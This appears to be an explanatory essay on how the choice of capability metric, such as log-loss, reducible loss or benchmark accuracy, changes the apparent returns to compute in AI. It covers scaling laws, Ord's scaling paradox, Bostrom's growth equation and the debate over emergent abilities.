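# How the choice of capability metric changes the apparent returns to compute in AI

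## What does it mean for returns to compute to diminish?

Returns to compute are the improvement in an AI model that comes from additional computation. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold in total. The models have plainly improved, but people disagree about whether they have improved a lot or a little for so much extra compute. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure improvement.

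*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that researchers reported progress in accuracy, game ratings, loss and several other units, and that gains in many of them were hard to interpret. For example, a classifier gains five points of accuracy whether it goes from 89% to 94% or from 94.99% to 99.99%, but the number of mistakes falls by a little under half in the first case and about five-hundredfold in the second.

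### Training, inference and effective compute

Developers use training compute once, to build the model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP. Inference compute is what the model uses each time it works on a task, and it increases when the model produces more intermediate reasoning or makes more attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift from scaling up training compute to scaling up inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares the two to ways an employer can get better work from staff, by giving them more years of training or more time for each task.

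Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, which raw operation counts don't capture. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a newer design needed 44 times less training compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Effective compute accounts for these gains by multiplying training compute by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and the efficiency of training to AlexNet's accuracy rose 25-fold, so Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, though they labelled the estimate speculative.

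The efficiency multiplier is less fixed than such a figure suggests. It depends on the task: Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years. It can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the multiplier as a function of the compute at which one compares two algorithms, and warns that it can appear to grow over time merely because the models have grown. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that the multiplier is also always relative to a chosen level of performance.

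Switching the performance scale from accuracy to error rate doesn't change the effective-compute multiplier, because two models that match in accuracy also match in error rate. But this helps only in measuring the input. The multiplier measures the compute saved at a fixed level of performance, not how far apart two levels are.

### Three senses of "returns"

Let C be compute and y some measure of capability. "Returns" can mean three things: the gain in y from one more unit of compute, which economists call the marginal return; the gain in y from each doubling of compute; or the elasticity, which is the percentage change in y for a one per cent change in C. People switch between these meanings, even though returns can diminish in one sense while increasing in another.

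Three simple curves show how. The table compares a starting point of 1,000 units of compute with a later point of 1,000,000 units.

| Curve | Value of one more unit | Value of one more doubling | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = log C | falls to 1/1,000 | stays the same | falls from 0.14 to 0.07 |
| y = C^0.15 | falls to about 1/355 | rises 2.8-fold | stays at 0.15 |
| y = C^1.25 | rises 5.6-fold | rises about 5,600-fold | stays at 1.25 |

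On the logarithmic curve, each added unit of compute raises y by less than the one before, but each doubling raises it by the same amount. This pattern is called log-linear returns. The other two curves are power laws of the form y = kC^a, where C is compute and the exponent a is the elasticity. On these curves, multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies y by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.15, each doubling of compute raises y by about 11%. Because that 11% applies to a larger y each time, the gain per doubling grows even as the gain per unit shrinks. The gain per unit, or marginal return, rises only when the exponent is above one. In a 2026 review of capability metrics, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, lists log-linear and power-law scaling as two common patterns and adds that in some cases there may be no consistent relationship.

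These three curves could all describe the same set of models. If scores follow C^1.25, raising each score to the power 0.12 makes them follow C^0.15, and taking logarithms instead makes them follow log C, up to a constant factor. Neither transformation changes the models or their ranking. This matters in practice because, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) observes, researchers often select a metric for ranking models accurately, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything. Elasticity requires both meaningful distances and a real zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's game rating doesn't change any prediction about who will win, but it changes the percentage by which each rating grows.

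The choice of scale can decide a policy question. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that marginal returns to compute shrink so much that developers with small fixed budgets will end up close to the leaders. A year later the same three researchers, with Fogelson and colleagues, showed that this conclusion depends on the metric. Suppose one developer's effective compute, C, triples every year and another's grows fifteenfold. On a measure with a ceiling, such as accuracy, both approach the ceiling and the gap closes. If capability grows as log C, the gap widens by the same amount every year, even though marginal returns are falling for both. Under a mild technical condition, the gap closes on an unbounded measure only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is itself very slow.

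"Diminishing returns" also has a looser meaning. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-sentence note on gwern.net, says that people really mean progress worse than the known power laws would predict. Marginal returns could fall steeply without meeting this definition, as long as progress matched the prediction.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

Most charts of AI progress against compute have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, because the amounts of compute differ too much to show clearly on a linear one. OpenAI's successive language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a 70-fold increase each time. On a linear axis with GPT-4 10 centimetres from the origin, GPT-3 would be 1.5 millimetres from the origin and GPT-2 would be 0.02 millimetres from it. A logarithmic axis spaces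 the three models almost evenly.

A logarithmic compute axis also straightens the curve. Suppose a model's test score rises ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, starting from one unit. The first ten points take 9 more units, the next ten take 90 and the ten after that take 900, but the chart shows three equal steps along a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), another of Ord's essays, makes this criticism of a well-known chart of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The chart shows accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students rising in a nearly straight line, even though the returns to compute are diminishing severely. A logarithmic vertical axis has the reverse effect. On the usual chart of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, exponential growth appears as a straight line and so looks less dramatic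 than it was.

The complaint is right that the marginal return to compute falls, but that doesn't show the chart is wrong. A logarithmic compute axis accurately shows the gain per doubling, which may well be the more useful quantity for someone whose budget grows by multiples. Readers go wrong when they take the straight line to mean constant returns without distinguishing the gain per doubling from the gain per additional unit of compute.

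When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity. The slope has to come from the numbers on the axes, because stretching either axis changes how steep the line looks. Ord is pessimistic about scaling because this slope is small when the measure is log-loss.

### Growth over time

When compute grows exponentially, a capability measure follows a different curve over time than it does against compute. If compute rises fivefold a year, a measure that scales as log C rises in a straight line over time. A measure that scales as C^0.15 grows by about 27% a year, which is exponential growth, even though each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before. A measure that scales as C^1.25 grows about 7.5-fold a year. An exponential trend over time is therefore no evidence of rising returns to compute. It can result from rapid growth in compute combined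 with a small exponent, in which case it slows when compute growth slows.

Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into one score. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, and estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If training compute were the only cause, the score would rise about six points per doubling, and each year's 14 points would take five times as much additional compute as the year before. But training compute is probably not the only cause. The straight line begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch gives a rate of only 6 points a year for the older kind of model, though it estimates a single rate of compute growth for the whole period. Better training methods and heavier use of inference compute presumably account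 for some of the difference, but the trend over time isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

Even the choice to measure inputs in operations or money somewhat changes the apparent returns. Epoch estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold, so the same progress looks somewhat better per dollar than per FLOP.

### Bostrom's equation and its missing unit

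Much of the interest in returns to compute comes from a larger question: could AI systems that help to improve AI set off a runaway process? The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this question a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes the equation as true by definition, which seems right. Recalcitrance is simply whatever amount of effort a unit of improvement turns out to take. The equation acquires content only when someone says how O and R will change.

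*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) assumes that optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, plus a fixed contribution from outside. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth levels off and intelligence rises almost linearly, with no explosion. Benthall says that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. That seems too strong, because the reading group's guide lists several routes to greater intelligence, including drugs and better diet, on which Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise. Benthall also observes, more convincingly, that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance.

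Without a unit for intelligence, the contrast between constant and rising recalcitrance (the effort needed per unit of gain) has no fixed meaning. Suppose a system's intelligence score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years while the effort behind it also doubles each year. Twice the effort produces twice the gain, so recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. Now suppose a second observer scores the same system by counting doublings, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 for the same years. Effort still doubles each year but adds only one point each time, so recalcitrance doubles annually and growth is linear.

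This might not trouble Bostrom much. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of his book by a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes that he called his equations "intended for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. He also imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and remarked that the number would give us no idea what it could do. This is a reasonable defence of a toy model, but anyone who claims that intelligence is becoming harder or easier to increase still has to say what they are measuring. A commenter in the reading group asked whether a faster computer is twice as smart because it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a constant because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

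Whether any one unit deserves the role is a harder question, but there is no shortage of candidates:

- Log-loss is the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better.
- Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly, and it cannot go above 100%.
- The error rate is the share of attempts that fail. Engineers often express it in "nines" of reliability, with 99% success counting as two nines and 99.9% as three.
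- An Elo rating is a score from wins and losses, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Capability indices use related statistics to place models and test questions on a common scale.
- Step accuracy is the probability that a model gets one step of a longer task right.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
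- Economic value is what the model's work is worth in money.
- Research productivity is how much AI progress a given amount of AI labour, human labour and compute produces. It bears most directly on Bostrom's equation, because the progress it measures can feed back into the effort on the right-hand side.

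## Why do returns look so poor when measured by log-loss?

Developers train a language model to lower its log-loss, and scaling laws describe how slowly that loss falls as compute grows. Under the first widely known law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. That figure depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach on ordinary text. The philosopher Toby Ord got the arithmetic right, but he took the figure as proof that AI scales poorly.

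### A small example

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave the tokens that appeared probabilities of 50%, 10%, 80% and 2%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.30, 0.22 and 3.91. Their average, 1.78 nats per token, is the model's log-loss on the passage. More than half of the total comes from the token with a probability of 2%. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

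If a model's log-loss is L, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the right tokens is e^−L. This is about 17% for the passage above. A loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20.

### From a pure power law to a law with a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages. They found that when developers divide compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a power law:

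L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and each tenfold increase cuts it by 11%.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten eventually. Many different words could reasonably come next in a text, and this unpredictability (its entropy) sets a floor under the loss. They also noticed that their equations would eventually conflict, because compute-efficient training used new data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would fall below the loss predicted from the amount of data. The two predictions met at roughly 10^24 FLOP and 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the numbers were highly uncertain.

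Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula itself. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69, is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor that knew the true probabilities of the text. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. People often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their results. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

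Extra compute has to pay for both parameters and data, so a tenfold increase buys only about three times as much of each. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the formula that results when developers choose the best split:

L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant, and α and β are the exponents on parameters and data. With Hoffmann's exponents, κ is about 0.15, three times Kaplan's exponent. But κ applies only to the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor.

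### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, starts from Kaplan's chart of loss against compute. The line appears to fall steadily because both axes are logarithmic, but compute rises a millionfold as the loss falls from 6 to 3.

Because a lower loss is better, Ord defines "accuracy" as 1/loss, which is different from the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy in this sense rises as the 0.05 power of compute, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy, which means halving the loss, therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The data required rises as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a modest power of its size, and the powers they encounter are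 rarely above three.

Ord also argues that better algorithms don't change the 20th power in the formula. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they lower only the constant in front. He concludes from the Chinchilla results that the compute required grows even faster than a power law would predict, because the curve in that paper flattens on logarithmic axes, while Kaplan's is a straight line.

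Returns look poor mostly because accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss. Loss is already a logarithm, so its reciprocal is a rather odd unit. If accuracy meant the typical probability that the model gives to the right token, the same fall in loss from 6 to 3 would be a twentyfold gain rather than a doubling. This also weakens the comparison with tractability in computer science, because the exponent here depends on which measure of quality someone picks, while the size of a computational problem is usually something one can count, such as the number of cities on a salesman's route.

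### Where the zero belongs

Saying that the loss has halved makes sense only if zero is a meaningful baseline. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text other than web pages and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount. If that amount were 0.5, a model whose loss falls from 6 to 3 on web pages would go from 6.5 to 3.5 on the other text, so Ord's accuracy would rise by 86% instead of 100%. The loss falls by 3 in both cases, but the ratio changes, and Ord's exponent is calculated from the ratio.

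Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point with a thought experiment in which random tokens are added to the test text. No model can predict these tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same amount. They suggested that the loss above this artificial floor would be a more meaningful measure than the total, and that even a small fall in it could represent a large gain in quality. The same reasoning applies to the randomness in ordinary text.

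If the floor is 1.7, as Kaplan conjectured, the reducible loss in Ord's example falls from 4.3 to 1.3, a factor of 3.3, while the total loss falls by a factor of 2. Averaged over this range, compute rises as roughly the 12th power of 1/reducible loss, compared with the 20th power of 1/total loss.

The floor matters more for larger models because it makes up more of the remaining loss. The table shows the losses that the Chinchilla formula predicts for the compute budgets of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The predictions use corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) and assume that developers split each budget optimally between parameters and data. They are not measurements of the three models, and the last row extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula.

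| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Reducible loss | 1/total loss | 1/reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.90 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 12.0 |

By Ord's measure, 1/total loss, the first 75-fold increase in compute brings a 10% improvement and the next 67-fold increase brings only 5%. Yet each increase cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half. No amount of compute could halve a total loss of 2.2, because 1.1 is below the irreducible loss.

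Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute on the corrected constants and about 90 times on Hoffmann's original exponents, so compute rises as roughly the sixth power of 1/reducible loss. Subtracting the floor therefore removes most of the apparent severity of Ord's result, in which compute rose as the 20th power. The sixth power is still higher than computer scientists like to see, and the gain from each additional FLOP still shrinks.

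### Does the floor cause the bend?

In the Chinchilla formula, it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the algebra for a general scaling law with a floor:

log(L − E) = log K − κ log C

On logarithmic axes, reducible loss is a straight line with slope −κ. Total loss flattens out because the irreducible loss, E, is fixed and makes up a growing share of it. So the flattening that Ord reads as worse scaling can appear even when reducible loss falls at the same proportional rate throughout.

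A straight line can also fit the total loss well over a limited range of compute. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two laws on a common scale. At 10^20 FLOP, the predicted losses are close, at 2.64 for Kaplan and 2.61 for Chinchilla. At 10^26 FLOP they are 1.32 and 1.80, and the Kaplan figure is below Hoffmann's floor. Kaplan's law predicts lower loss at large scale only because it omits the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that this omission contributed to the difference between the reported exponents, along with Kaplan's use of small models and a narrower way of counting parameters. It recommends including a floor when fitting loss to compute.

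This explanation is partly circular, because researchers don't measure E independently. They choose the value that makes the remaining loss fit power laws best, so a bend with some other cause could also show up as a floor. There is still reason to believe in the floor, because text is plainly unpredictable to some degree, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted the data closely, apart from five runs with very little training data for the model's size. But Hoffmann and colleagues also observed a bend in the relation between compute and the best model size. The floor can't explain that bend, because their formula includes the floor and still makes the relation exactly straight.

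The value of E is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published figure and found that the reported formula fitted them badly, partly because the optimiser had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed the early stopping. Besiroglu's fit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and changed the two exponents to 0.35 and 0.37. For a model with a total loss of 1.90, the higher E cuts the reducible loss from 0.21 to 0.08. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists the choice of irreducible loss among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations.

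The fitted floor, E, may not depend on the text alone. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models than for models that predict text token by token. If E measured only the unpredictability of language, it should be the same for both. Zero is a more meaningful reference point for reducible loss than for total loss, but its position depends on an estimate of E, and errors in that estimate matter most for the best models.

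### Small differences over long texts

Log-loss is an average per token, while the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one model's loss is d nats lower than another's, a text of n tokens is typically e^(nd) times as likely under the first model. A difference of 0.01 nats makes each token only 1% more likely on average, but it makes a text of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times as likely. The gap of 0.09 nats between the last two rows of the table makes a text of that length about 10^40 times as likely.

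A 5% fall in total loss can therefore be a large difference in how well two models predict a document. But the ratio grows with the length of the text, so a ratio of 10^40 doesn't mean the better model is 10^40 times as capable.

Averaging can also hide important changes that affect only a few tokens. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do.

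Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned the accumulation of evidence over a text into a measure of capability, and Epoch AI calls the method the Direct Approach. It asks how much text a judge would need to read in order to tell a model's output from a human's. The method rests on an identity from information theory:

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

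Log-loss is cross-entropy. If E is interpreted as the entropy of the text, then E is the floor and the KL divergence is the reducible loss. The KL divergence measures how easily an ideal observer can distinguish the two sources of text.

An ideal judge knows the exact probability of every token under both the human source and the model. The judge starts at even odds and updates after each token. On human text, each token adds evidence for a human author that on average equals the model's reducible loss, in nats. If the judge stops at 90% confidence either way, the average number of tokens read is about 1.76 divided by the reducible loss, which is about 5, 10 and 21 tokens for the three rows of the table.

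Real judges are much worse than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the lengths by a "slowdown factor" to account for the evidence people miss. With a factor of 50, one of several they plot, the three lengths become about 230, 500 and 1,050 tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* gives the general rule that halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs.

Measured this way, capability has no ceiling and rises as a power law in compute. The exponent is the same κ, between 0.15 and 0.18, so returns per FLOP still diminish. Barnett and Besiroglu guessed, very roughly, that transformative AI might need to stay indistinguishable for 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. With the corrected constants, going from 3,000 to 140,000 tokens would take about two billion times as much compute.

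The inference from text length to ability is less certain than the mathematics. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if experts can't tell a model from a human scientist over a long enough text, the model must be about as competent as one. That seems reasonable, but they point out that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, just as a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. They therefore treat their compute estimates as upper bounds. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett's explanation of the approach, adds that reaching the floor would take infinite compute, so he places human-level performance slightly above it. The slowdown factor is also largely a guess, and the scaling law comes from general text, not scientific work.

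### Expected and unexpected diminishing returns

Ord's complaint is about progress per unit of resources, and he doesn't claim that log-loss settles how much AI progress matters. He grants that progress over time has been impressive, that AI's effects in the world may scale much better than the technical measures, and that financial returns might even grow faster than compute. He also thinks early enthusiasts had good reason for optimism, because companies could afford to increase compute by a factor of thousands and the possible benefits were enormous.

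The pseudonymous writer Gwern had addressed the same complaint two months before Ord's essay, in comments on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Press reports in November 2024 claimed that new models at several leading companies were falling short of expectations, and the economist Scott Sumner took this as a sign of the diminishing returns he had predicted. Gwern replied that returns had always diminished, and that researchers had measured the decline and used it to plan their models. The reports mattered because they hinted at something worse than the predicted decline. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* also uses the predicted decline as its standard.

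Gwern then distinguished four things the reports could have meant. A training run might have failed for technical reasons. A model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than expected. It might have predicted text as well as expected without improving on benchmarks. Or it might have improved on benchmarks without seeming more useful. Only the second would be a failure of the scaling law for loss.

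Gwern's standard is the right one for deciding whether a new model is a disappointment. It doesn't address Ord's objection to the returns the scaling law itself predicts, because a model can match the predicted curve exactly and still use far too much compute for what it adds.

Lu starts from the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss, which is proportional to that loss raised to the power −1/κ. This law doesn't specify how much electricity, hardware or time it takes to supply the compute, and those depend on efficiency. Lu takes diminishing returns to mean that each further improvement requires more and more of these resources unless efficiency keeps doubling.

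Repeated efficiency gains partly answer Ord's point about algorithms. A single threefold gain only changes a constant, as he says, but a threefold gain every year makes effective compute grow exponentially, and the reducible loss then falls by a steady percentage each year. Lu models a developer with a fixed annual budget of physical resources and an exponent κ of 0.063. Without efficiency gains, halving the reducible loss would take about 60,000 years. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, it would take about 20 years.

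Lu chose that exponent for illustration, and it is much lower than the 0.15 implied by Hoffmann's fit. With 0.15, the estimate falls from 20 years to about seven.

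## Why do benchmark scores stay flat, climb and then level off?

When researchers plot benchmark accuracy against the logarithm of compute, they usually get an S-shaped curve. Small models score about as well as guessing, larger ones improve quickly, and the best ones level off near 100%. Over the same range, reducible loss can fall by a constant fraction with each doubling of compute. Much of the S shape arises because scoring turns many small predictions into one right or wrong answer.

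### How steady improvement produces an S

Suppose an answer is correct only if all T of its tokens are correct, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The model's accuracy is then p^T. When p rises from 50% to 70%, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17%. On a 20-token answer, the same improvement raises accuracy from 0.0001% to 0.08%, and the model would probably score zero both times on a test with a few hundred questions.

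Fogelson and colleagues combine this with the scaling law for loss. If the reducible loss per token is L = AC^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants, then p is roughly e^(−L) and

accuracy = p^T = exp(−ATC^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S, when plotted against log compute. The table uses an α of 0.15, as in the Chinchilla law, so each 100-fold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. The starting loss of 0.32 is arbitrary.

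| Relative compute | Chance of getting one token right | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 20 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 20% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 10^2 | 85% | 45% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 10^4 | 92% | 67% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 10^6 | 96% | 82% | 45% | 2% |
| 10^8 | 98% | 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 10^10 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The last three columns show different parts of the same curve. When the answer is four times as long, the curve keeps its shape, but reaching the same accuracy takes about 10,000 times as much compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds the most accuracy, about 13 points, when accuracy is around 37%. The gain from each additional FLOP peaks much earlier, at an accuracy of about 0.05%. Early in the visible climb, each doubling of compute therefore adds more accuracy than the one before, while each additional FLOP already adds less.

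Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark's overall accuracy adds up the separate curves of its questions. The shape of the overall curve therefore depends on which questions the test contains. If they are all about equally hard, models begin to solve many of them at around the same level of compute, and the climb is steep.

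### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Because scores start flat, they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the metric, and used the p^T calculation to explain how. They tested the idea by asking four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but improved smoothly when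 they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them. If the right answer is 12,345, a model that writes 12,845 scores zero under the first method but is only one edit away under the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions, because a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

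"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps in score by an automatic criterion, and four did in a list of cases labelled by hand. Over 92% of the hand-labelled cases came from two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise. The small share of metrics with jumps is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the 39 measure gender bias rather than ability.

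Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google language models. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created jumps in image classifiers, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. But the paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, and it doesn't rule out that language models can have real ones.

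In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that scores on some benchmarks stayed flat at first even when the metric was changed. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, accuracy improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

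The p^T calculation can't explain this for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which can improve gradually, and still found a threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were spreading probability more evenly across the options without getting better at identifying the correct one. This weakens Schaeffer's LaMDA result somewhat, because the same change can make a Brier score improve smoothly.

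However, Du's models improved gradually once they had passed the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The finding supports Wei's claim about unpredictability more than any claim about suddenness, because someone who saw only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no sign of the later improvement. The finding is also fairly narrow, since Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, and the figure of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens. GSM8K, where a model must write out several steps of working, may still fit Schaeffer's explanation.

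Wu and Lo (2025) suggest another cause in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They separated questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat.

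*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that individual abilities appear abruptly, at random points in training, while loss falls smoothly. Patching a handful of attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words, produced an ability before the model would have acquired it naturally. Loss can still fall smoothly if it averages over many skills that the model learns at different times. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. In some cases, repeated training runs fall into two separate groups instead of clustering around an average.

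Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the jumps on exact-match tests, but there also seems to be good evidence that some abilities appear abruptly. Either way, a score near zero is poor evidence that extra compute has had no effect.

### How well compute predicts scores

If the S-curve were the same everywhere, developers could fit it to small models and predict the scores of large ones. Owen (2024) took an early step by fitting S-shaped curves to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores as a function of compute. Two papers from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions.

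*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read or rose suddenly. Small changes to the set-up could change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways.

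Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, found that a simple formula predicted scores well:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

This is the same Gompertz curve, with answer length absorbed into the constant A. The researchers fitted it separately to 12 benchmarks, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used in the fit. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. Predicting loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors roughly three times as large, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the accuracy estimate.

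The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues tested whether scores follow a straight line once loss is transformed in a simple way, and they counted sudden S-shaped improvement as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues assumed an S-shaped curve. They also kept the training recipe and data mix fixed, and left out models that scored less than five points above chance. Their predictions therefore begin after the initial flat part of the curve, where a forecast would be most useful. The 6.7-fold increase in compute is also little more than a year's growth at the recent rate.

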